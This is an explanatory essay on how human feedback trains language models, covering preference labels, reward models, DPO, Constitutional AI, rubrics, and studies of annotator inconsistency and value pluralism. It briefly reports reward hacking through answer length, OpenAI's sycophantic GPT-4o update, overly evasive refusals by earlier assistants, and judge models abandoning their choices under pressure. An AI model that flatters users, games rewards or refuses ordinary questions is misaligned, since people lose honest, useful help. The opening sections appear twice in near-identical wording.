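# Human feedback for language models beyond preference rankings: criticism, deliberation and community input

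## How does human feedback reach a language model, and what forms can it take?

Human feedback is any judgment people make about a language model's behaviour that its developers use to change that behaviour. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. The model learns a lot about language and facts this way, but it doesn't learn a consistent way to respond to users. Developers teach it that in a later phase called post-training, where they use most human feedback. The most common form of feedback is the preference label, which records that a person preferred one of the model's answers to another. Researchers and companies have also tried written criticism, lists of criteria, structured discussion, testimony from people affected by a model, and public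 comment on the rules it should follow.

The choice among these forms matters most when no one has a correct answer to check against. For example, a parent might write that her fourteen-year-old daughter has decided eating meat is wrong, calls the rest of the family hypocrites, and keeps bringing it up. The parent disagrees and wants to know how to talk to her. Whatever a chatbot says will depend on some view of what parents and children owe each other.

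### From a text predictor to a tuned assistant

After only its first training, a model may continue the parent's message, adding more complaints or a string of other parents' questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that Lambert (2025) is still revising, gives a real example. Lambert had Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and some remarks about calendars. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two plain sentences.

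The standard method for training language models on human feedback took shape at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model called InstructGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors as annotators, people who judge a model's answers. The annotators first wrote good answers themselves, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. After this stage a model can respond to a prompt, but it has not yet been trained on which of two decent responses is better.

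First, the model generates several answers to the same prompt and an annotator ranks them. Suppose there are two answers. Answer A suggests asking the daughter what convinced her, telling her honestly where the parent disagrees, and working out together what the family will cook. Answer B suggests explaining that the household rule stands until she is older. The annotator picks A, and the dataset gains one entry containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The entry doesn't record whether the annotator thought A was more respectful or just better written. OpenAI gathered rankings like this for about 33,000 prompts. If several people judge the same answers, the developer also has to combine their judgments, by majority vote or another method. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step in the pipeline.

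No team of annotators can rank every answer a model will ever give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects those numbers to the labels:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

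The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) minus r(B), which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator will choose A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is about 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty over the whole dataset. If 69 out of 100 annotators chose A, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 69/31, or about 0.8.

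The percentage depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a high score does not mean that an answer is good in absolute terms. The formula also assumes, as Lambert explains, that each answer has a single underlying strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. The 31 people who chose B may come from homes where parents have the final say on such things, but the calculation would be the same if they had clicked the wrong button.

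Reinforcement learning comes last. The developer takes a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the language model answers them, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is

> average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

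where the distance is a standard measure, the KL divergence, of how far the model's probabilities have moved since reinforcement learning began. A larger β holds the model closer to where it started. Developers need this brake because the reward model is a stand-in for the annotators, and a language model under enough pressure will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Length is a well-known one. If annotators had happened to favour longer answers, our parent might get six paragraphs where two would do, and no person need have read any of them during this stage: human judgment arrives only through the scores.

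The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Judged by annotators' preferences, it worked very well. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, and when the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Annotators who had contributed no training data favoured it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues said, though, that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and themselves, and not to any broader notion of "human values". They also asked for more work on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do, such as the parent's question.

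Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that, for a fully tuned model, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after tuning to its probability before, plus a term that is the same for A and B and so drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore fit the language model's own probabilities to the preference labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does this with a simple classification loss and no reinforcement learning. People still give the same feedback, a choice between A and B.

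### Written principles in place of labels

Tens of thousands of labels are slow to collect, and reading them all reveals little about what a developer was aiming for. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made this criticism of their own earlier work at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, and tried replacing the human labels on harmfulness with about ten principles in plain English.

Anthropic started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. One prompt asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. Anthropic then instructed the model to write a critique of its answer, stating what was wrong with it and why. The model wrote that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When instructed to rewrite its answer, it advised against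 doing so. This cycle of critique and revision can be repeated several times, with a principle drawn at random each time. Anthropic then trained a model to imitate the final versions.

The next stage was RLHF, except that a language model replaced the human annotators in judging harmfulness. The newly trained model produced two answers to a prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to a given principle. Anthropic combined these choices with human labels on helpfulness, trained a reward model on them, and went on to reinforcement learning as before. For the parent's question, a principle might favour the answer that takes both the mother's and the daughter's convictions seriously, and a model applying it would presumably choose A. A person writes the principle once, and a model can then apply it to any number of answers.

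Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to ones that Anthropic had trained on human harmfulness labels. I don't think this clearly shows that principles work better than human labels, partly because the instructions to crowdworkers had also changed. The annotators for the older assistants had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the model had learned to avoid controversial questions in general. In the new test, crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Some of the improvement may come from Anthropic having worked out what behavior it wanted.

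## How does human feedback reach a language model, and what forms can it take?

Human feedback is any judgment people make about a language model's behaviour that its developers use to change that behaviour. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This gives it a wide knowledge of language and facts, but no consistent way of responding to users. It learns that in a later phase called post-training, which is where developers use most human feedback. The most common form of feedback is the preference label, which records that a person preferred one model answer to another. Researchers and companies have also tried written criticism, lists of criteria, structured discussion, testimony from people a model affects, and public comment on the rules it should follow.

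The choice among these forms matters most when there is no agreed answer to check a reply against. Suppose a mother tells a chatbot that her fourteen-year-old daughter has decided eating meat is wrong, calls the rest of the family hypocrites, and won't let it drop. The mother disagrees and wants to know how to talk to her. Any reply will depend on some view of what parents and children owe each other.

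### From a text predictor to a tuned assistant

A model that has had only its first training may continue the mother's message, adding more complaints or a string of other parents' questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still being revised, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without post-training, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in an online gambling law and calendars. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two plain sentences.

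The standard method for training a language model on human feedback took shape at OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model called InstructGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire 40 contractors as annotators, people who judge model answers. The annotators first wrote good answers themselves, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. After this stage, a model will reply to a question, but it has not yet been trained on which of two decent replies is better.

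The process starts with the model generating several answers to the same prompt and an annotator ranking them. Suppose answer A suggests asking the daughter what convinced her, telling her honestly where her mother disagrees, and working out together what the family will cook. Answer B suggests explaining that the household rule stands until she is older. If the annotator picks A, the dataset gains one entry with the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The entry doesn't record whether the annotator thought A was more respectful or just better written. OpenAI gathered rankings like this for about 33,000 prompts. If several people judge the same answers, the developer also has to combine their verdicts, by majority vote or some other method. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) counts this as a separate part of the pipeline.

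No team of annotators can rank every answer a model will ever give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects those numbers to the labels:

> P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

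The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) minus r(B), which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The logistic function of 0.8 is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator will choose A. The penalty in training is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is about 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty over the whole dataset. If 69 annotators in 100 chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 69/31, or about 0.8, the same gap as in this example.

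The percentage depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a high score does not mean that an answer is good in any absolute sense. The formula also assumes, as Lambert explains, that each answer has a single underlying strength and that people's choices reflect it with some noise. The 31 people who chose B may come from homes where parents have the final say on such matters, but the formula treats their choices the same way as accidental clicks.

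Reinforcement learning comes last. The developer takes a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the language model answers them, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is

> average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure, the KL divergence, of how far the model's probabilities have moved since reinforcement learning began. A larger β holds the model closer to where it started. Developers need this brake because the reward model is a stand-in for the annotators, and a language model under enough pressure will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Length is a well-known one. If annotators had happened to favour longer answers, the mother might get six paragraphs where two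 would do. Nobody need read any of them during this stage, since human judgment arrives only through the scores.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Judged by annotators' preferences, it worked very well. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and at equal size they chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. Annotators who had contributed no training data favoured it at about the same rate. However, Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and themselves, not to any broader notion of "human values". They also asked for more work on prompts that, like the mother's question, leave people disagreeing about what the model should do.

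A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does not use a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) retraces the derivation, which shows that, for a fully tuned model, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become since tuning began, plus a term that is the same for A and B and so cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore fit the language model's own probabilities to the preference labels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does this with a simple classification loss and no reinforcement learning. People still provide the same labels by choosing A or B.

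### Written principles in place of labels

Tens of thousands of human labels are slow to collect, and someone who read them all might still learn little about what the developer was aiming for. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made this criticism of RLHF, including their own earlier work at Anthropic, and tried replacing the human labels on harmfulness with about ten principles in plain English.

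Anthropic started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. In one, a crowdworker asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. Anthropic then instructed the model to write a critique of its answer, stating what was wrong or right with it and why. The model wrote that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When instructed to rewrite its answer, the model advised against doing it. This cycle can run several times, with a new principle drawn at random each time. Anthropic then trained a model to imitate the final versions.

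The next stage was RLHF, except that a language model replaced the human annotators in judging harmfulness. The newly trained model produced two answers to a prompt, and the judging model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to a given principle. Anthropic combined these choices with human labels on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then used reinforcement learning as before. For the mother's question, a principle might favour the answer that takes both her convictions and her daughter's seriously, and a model applying it would presumably choose A. Once a person has written a principle, the judging model can apply it to any number of answers.

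Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to ones that Anthropic had trained on human harmfulness labels. But the instructions had also changed, so this isn't clear evidence that principles work better than human labels. The older assistant's annotators had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and it often refused controversial questions as a result. In the new test, crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. Some of the improvement may come from Anthropic having a clearer idea of what it wanted.

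Using a model's labels also has a drawback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and a model's labels the reverse. Fifty annotators will disagree about the mother and her daughter, but one model applying one principle will produce much the same label every time, and if that label is wrong, the error will be repeated throughout the dataset.

### Who, in what form, and where

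Human feedback includes more than labels and principles. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey still awaiting peer review, sorts feedback mainly by form and then by source, among other criteria. Tracing a judgment from a person to a model mainly requires knowing who gives the feedback, what form it takes, and where it enters.

Feedback may come from a hired annotator, an expert, a member of an affected community (a group that the model's behaviour affects in particular ways), or a user whose behaviour developers treat as feedback without asking for an opinion. It may also come from a model, as in constitutional training, or from a program that runs tests. Tests work very well for computer code but don't help in the mother's case.

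Feedback can reach a language model by four routes. It can become training data, which is text for the model to imitate, or part of the reward. It can also go into a written specification of how the model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Finally, developers can use feedback to evaluate how a model behaves, though this changes nothing until somebody acts on the result. The table lists each form of feedback by its usual route, with invented examples.

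| Form | Example for the mother's question | Who might give it | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "A is better than B." | Annotator | Reward |
| Rating | "A gets 4 out of 5 for helpfulness." | Annotator | Reward |
| Demonstration or edit | A full reply, written or corrected by hand | Annotator or expert | Training data |
| Critique | "A never tells her that she can go on disagreeing." | Family counsellor | Training data, once a model has revised the answer |
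| Rubric | "Suggests asking for the daughter's reasons: 3 points. Mocks her view: minus 2." | Counsellor, or a model | Reward or evaluation |
| Discussion | Parents and teenagers hear each other out, then choose between A and B | Members of the public | Reward, through their labels, or a written specification |
| Rule | "On contested moral questions, help people talk; don't pick the winner." | Developer, perhaps after public consultation | Written specification, and from there training data and reward |

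A critique is prose, but the reward used in training is a number, so a developer who wants to train on critiques has to convert them. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) shows one way to do this. A model receives its own answer with the criticism and writes several revisions, a scoring function picks the one that best incorporates the criticism, and the developer fine-tunes on that revision. A rubric, which is a list of criteria for checking an answer item by item, is easier to turn into a number. A language model now usually does the checking and often writes the rubric too.

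Discussion differs from the other entries in the table because it happens before any feedback is recorded. In deliberation, people exchange reasons and information before they judge. A group may talk for an afternoon and still record only "A is better than B", which the reward model will process like any other label.

### What developers report using now

According to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, most large training pipelines still rely mainly on labels that pick one of two answers. In their own accounts from 2026, the companies running these pipelines describe a more mixed approach.

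Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude at several stages of training, according to the company's *Claude's new constitution*, from January. Claude draws on the constitution to produce practice conversations, answers in line with its values, and rankings of possible answers, which can all be used to train later models. People shape the text directly, and in *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank more than a dozen outside commenters, as well as Claude models that gave feedback on drafts. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a training mix of documents in keeping with the constitution, high-quality conversations that show good responses to hard questions, and a diverse set of training environments.

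OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that instruction-following, safety limits and personality often call for different techniques. The company takes suggestions for the Model Spec from feedback forms, published criticism and organised public input. It has also released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that test whether its models behave as the Spec describes. The mother's complaint about a preachy answer could therefore lead to a rule or a test without becoming a label.

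Tülu 3, an openly documented model from late 2024, was trained on roughly a million examples of instructions with answers, a million preference pairs, and ten thousand prompts whose answers a program could check. Developers have since come to use far more of these checkable prompts, mostly for mathematics and code. Lambert reports that model-generated feedback has spread widely without displacing human data, which companies still regard as a serious advantage. NVIDIA, for example, has combined human preference labels with judgments from language models. Lambert knows of no study that has measured the best balance between human and model feedback across a broad range of tasks, and the leading companies do not publish their training methods in full.

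The survey and the companies can both be right. When Claude uses the constitution to rank two answers, its ranking has the form of a preference label and can train a reward model like any other. But the human judgment behind it comes largely from the people who wrote and commented on the constitution, and no annotator needs to see the two answers.

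## What do preference labels fail to record about people's values?

A preference label doesn't record how much the annotator cared, what she would have picked from better options, whether she would give the same answer again, or whether she would stand by her choice on reflection. People who want to improve labels rather than replace them can answer some of these complaints well, but others less well.

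### Strength of feeling

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two replies to the mother whose daughter has given up meat. Sixty mildly prefer answer A, which suggests hearing the daughter out. The other forty strongly object to A, because they think it teaches parents to bargain over their own rules, and they choose B. Say that getting A instead of B is worth +1 to each of the sixty and −5 to each of the forty. The total is 60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140, so B is much the better answer on this reckoning. The labels contain only a 60–40 split. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of A, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards A. The gap stays the same however strongly the forty feel:

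| Value of A over B to each of the forty | Sum over all 100 people | Reward gap fitted to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +20 | 0.41 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0.41 |
| −5 | −140 | 0.41 |

The middle column is only meaningful if one person's 1 is the same size as another's, which philosophers and economists have long disputed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that such comparisons sometimes make sense, since one person's severe illness should outweigh another's inconvenience at wearing a mask. But they argue that any such comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory can't supply. Counting everyone's choice equally is also a moral position, with the practical advantage that nobody gains by exaggerating.

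Strength of feeling also matters when there is only one person to satisfy, a case that requires no comparisons between people. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can reliably find the model a developer likes best using only "A is better than B" labels. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts. The first gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second writes the better birthday poem. One developer cares mostly about medicine and another mostly about poems, but they agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they would produce identical labels. Any method must then return the same model to both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those as well.

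Preference labels don't reliably record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A Bradley–Terry model infers a larger reward gap when a larger share of people choose A, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that this share can be the same for improvements of very different importance. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, though the medical improvement matters far more. Most datasets also hold only one label for each pair of answers, so they don't show what share of people prefer each answer.

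Their remedy is to ask annotators what they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs, although no money changed hands. Training then fits the reward gap to the stated amount w by minimising

> (r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w)²

so an improvement worth five dollars counts five times as much as an improvement worth one. The annotators reported, anecdotally, that the question added roughly 6–10% to the time each label took.

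Whitfill and Slocum first tested this on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say directly which model they preferred. In 401 trials, ordinary DPO leaned towards the preferred model 83% of the time, and the version using payments 90%. They then trained a full chatbot with each method. On pairs of answers kept out of training, the two chatbots favoured the better answer about equally often, at 51.1% and 51.6%. When each pair was weighted by what annotators would pay, the payment version led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It trailed by 55.6% to 66.7% on pairs that differed only in style, a desirable result for a method meant to emphasise the differences people care about. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts where a model's answers are compared with GPT-4's, its win rate rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. This is a real improvement, but the model was weak and the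 method still needs to be tested on a strong one.

Whitfill and Slocum's method would only partly fix the example of the sixty and the forty. To put annotators on a common scale, it divides each person's amounts by that person's own standard deviation. The forty's strong objection remains after the division if they care much more about parental authority than about other prompts, but most of it disappears if they feel strongly about everything. Whitfill and Slocum don't claim to solve this problem. They state that they are serving one developer's preferences, not combining those of many people.

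### Options that nobody offered

An annotator can only choose among the answers on the screen. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, both groups will still choose one, perhaps because it is warmer or shorter, and the labels won't record that they disagreed about whether the reply should draw on faith.

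To find out how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60. Every prompt came with a default reply from Meta's Llama model and three that the researchers picked by hand to cover different values. They analyzed the results on two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on physical and economic security ("survival" values) to an emphasis on self-expression.

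In every country, people's choices were spread widely over both scales, with the largest number near the middle. The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, which matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi. The GPT-4o judge that placed the models' answers on the scales agreed with the researchers' classification of the hand-selected replies 80–91% of the time. Individual placements are therefore somewhat unreliable, but errors at that rate couldn't easily produce such a lopsided pattern.

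Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times independently on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, only 15% of the sets of four answers produced this way included one that expressed traditional values. If each run has a 4% chance of producing such an answer, four runs have about a 15% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.96⁴). Raising that to 60% would take about 23 runs, which is too many answers for an annotator to compare. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help either, because different words can express the same values.

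Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask one model to write all four answers together and tell it that the answers should represent diverse values. The model writes the second answer with the first in its context, so a secular first answer makes a religious second one more likely. Although the instruction doesn't include religion, tradition or any other particular value, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-minded answer rose from 30% to 53%.

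They also checked whether the wider choice changes what a model can learn. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset built to capture differences between people, and made three versions of the candidate answers: independent runs of one Llama model, independent runs of 21 different models, and a negatively correlated set from the same Llama model. The GPT-4o judge then labelled the answers as an annotator who always favours particular values, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on either of the independent versions barely changed, and the judge preferred them to the original model at close to chance rates. The judge preferred models fine-tuned on the negatively correlated answers around 70–90% of the time. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, a person might see a smaller change. The comparison between the three versions is more reliable, because all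 three used the same judge.

Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same answers. Annotators also wrote a reason for their choice in 44% of comparisons.

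Defenders of labels can answer this complaint more easily than the other three, since the annotator's task doesn't change. But a model still generates the four options. It may have learned about some ways of life only from outsiders' accounts, and few devout parents might give the reply it writes for a devout parent. An annotator who notices this still has to pick one of the four options. Even when the dataset contains a disagreement, the trained model may not reflect it, because averaging the labels can hide it again.

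### Whether people would choose the same way again

Psychologists have found reasons to doubt an assumption behind training on labels, that a choice reflects something fairly lasting in the person who made it. In one type of experiment, a researcher asks people which of two faces they find more attractive, secretly swaps the pictures, and asks them to explain their choice. In the original study, people noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect called choice blindness.

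In the preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick with annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, participants saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). One participant had chosen an answer explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which states that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

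Wu recorded every real choice before making the swap and never asked anyone to judge the same pair twice, so the study does not show that 91% of labels are arbitrary. Repeating the judgments would test their stability directly, and Wu lists this as future work. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), people looking at the swapped answer gave reasons that fitted the one they had originally chosen, so people often retained some memory of their original judgment. In 42 cases the reasons fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 they were too vague to match to either. Some participants may also have noticed the swap without reporting it. Nine people raised no objection during the task but described the manipulation afterwards.

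The results also call for caution because fifty crowdworkers are a small sample, language models did the first sorting of the justifications, and ordinary annotation rarely involves a page with only one answer on it. If anything, the experiment seems to cast more doubt on written reasons than on labels, since the labels recorded real choices but crowdworkers also wrote confident explanations of choices nobody had made. A developer who asks annotators to explain their choices may collect some of these explanations too.

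Wu also tested the effect of unreliable labels by reversing some of those in Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 pairs and training reward models on the altered data. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers for a small model (86 million parameters), while a larger one (2 billion) needed about 33% for the same effect. Reward models are usually checked by how often they score the preferred answer higher, and this rate fell only slightly. For the small model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

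The Bradley–Terry formula shows how both can happen. Suppose 69% of annotators prefer A, which gives a reward gap of 0.8. Reversing 30% of the labels at random leaves A with 0.69 × 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.3, or about 58% of the labels, and the gap shrinks to about 0.3. A is still ahead, so the reward model still ranks the pair correctly. Wu regards this as a hidden failure, because a developer who checks only accuracy wouldn't notice it. A defender of labels can point out that random mistakes don't change the order of the answers. If every gap shrinks by the same factor, the developer can get the same trained model by reducing β, which limits how far reinforcement learning changes the model, by that factor.

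Mistakes that aren't random are a bigger worry. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest reward gaps, the reward model lost nearly everything it had learned. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. The first result matters because people's judgments are probably least steady on close calls. But Wu reversed all of those labels, and an unsure annotator would pick the "wrong" answer only about half the time, so the test is close to a worst case.

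The obvious way to handle inconsistent labels is to show annotators some pairs twice and give less weight to choices that change, or to have several people judge each pair. Having annotators discuss the answers first might also make their judgments steadier. Replacing them with language models looks less promising. When Wu falsely told fifteen models that they had chosen the other answer, nine of them almost always corrected the claim. But when Wu told the models that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

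### Approval and considered value

Someone could choose the more flattering of two answers every time, feel strongly about it, and still wish a month later that the chatbot had argued with her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think problems like this come from a mistake about what preferences are. They call an approach "preferentist" if it treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values, and satisfying them as the goal of alignment. Their paper is a philosophical argument with no experiments, and three parts of it apply directly to preference labels.

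First, a preference label ranks two options without recording the reason. People's values are concepts such as honesty, health and helpfulness, which describe a thing as well as praise it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model in which a person evaluates the options by each value that seems relevant, weighs those values against one another where she can, and then decides. A label records only the decision, so a developer can't tell whether an annotator chose answer A because it was respectful or because it was well written. Nor can the developer predict that annotators with these different reasons will disagree when the more respectful answer is less well written.

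Preference labels also fail to record that people sometimes can't weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she would risk poverty and a secure one where she would have no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equal. If she were merely indifferent, adding a small payment to one option would decide it, but in a choice like this it usually doesn't. An annotator who faces such a choice still has to pick one option. If a hundred annotators split evenly, the fitted reward gap is zero, as it would be if they were indifferent between two answers that differ only by a comma.

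Third, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators mostly don't report their own preferences. A company gives them guidelines and asks which answer is more helpful or less harmful. The result is a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment of how well an answer meets a particular standard, which can differ from what people want for themselves. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but many of them might also agree that it shouldn't. On this reading, RLHF already trains models towards a standard of good assistance, with labels as evidence of what the standard requires, and developers should say so and let the people affected negotiate the standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adopts the same reading and adds that labels stay fixed once collected, while users and the world change.

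An update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when a developer treats users' approval as the standard for good behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the model, then the main one in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that it had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like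 it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

The OpenAI case fits the argument, but it is weaker evidence against labels than it first appears. A thumbs-up from a user in the middle of a conversation differs from a trained annotator's comparison of two answers under written guidelines. OpenAI also blamed a combination of changes and couldn't isolate the effect of the buttons. Someone who wants to keep labels could ask annotators a better question, such as which answer a good adviser would give, and tell them that agreeing with the user earns no credit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept much of this, since they see labels as useful evidence. They also consider a learned reward reasonable for narrow jobs such as planning a trip or checking maths homework, where people know how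 to trade one consideration against another. The disagreement is over whether labels alone can teach an open-ended assistant a standard that people find hard to state and don't fully share.

### The case for keeping labels

Labels are popular because they are quick and easy to give. Someone who couldn't write a good reply to the mother, or explain what makes one good, can often still recognise the better of two. Developers can therefore cover tens of thousands of prompts and use the judgment of people who don't enjoy writing. Labels aren't always cheap, since the Community Alignment annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, but a slower method would cost more at the same rates.

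Developers can also get more out of each sitting. OpenAI split the InstructGPT rankings into pairs before training on them. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, argue that this throws information away, and train on the larger choice directly. The simplest version extends the Bradley–Terry formula to a set of any size:

> P(A chosen from the set) = e^r(A) / (sum of e^r for every answer in the set)

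If the three answers have rewards of 1.2, 0.4 and 0, their chances of being the annotator's favourite are 57%, 26% and 17%. If she also names a second choice, the same formula applies to the remaining two answers. With only two answers to begin with, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

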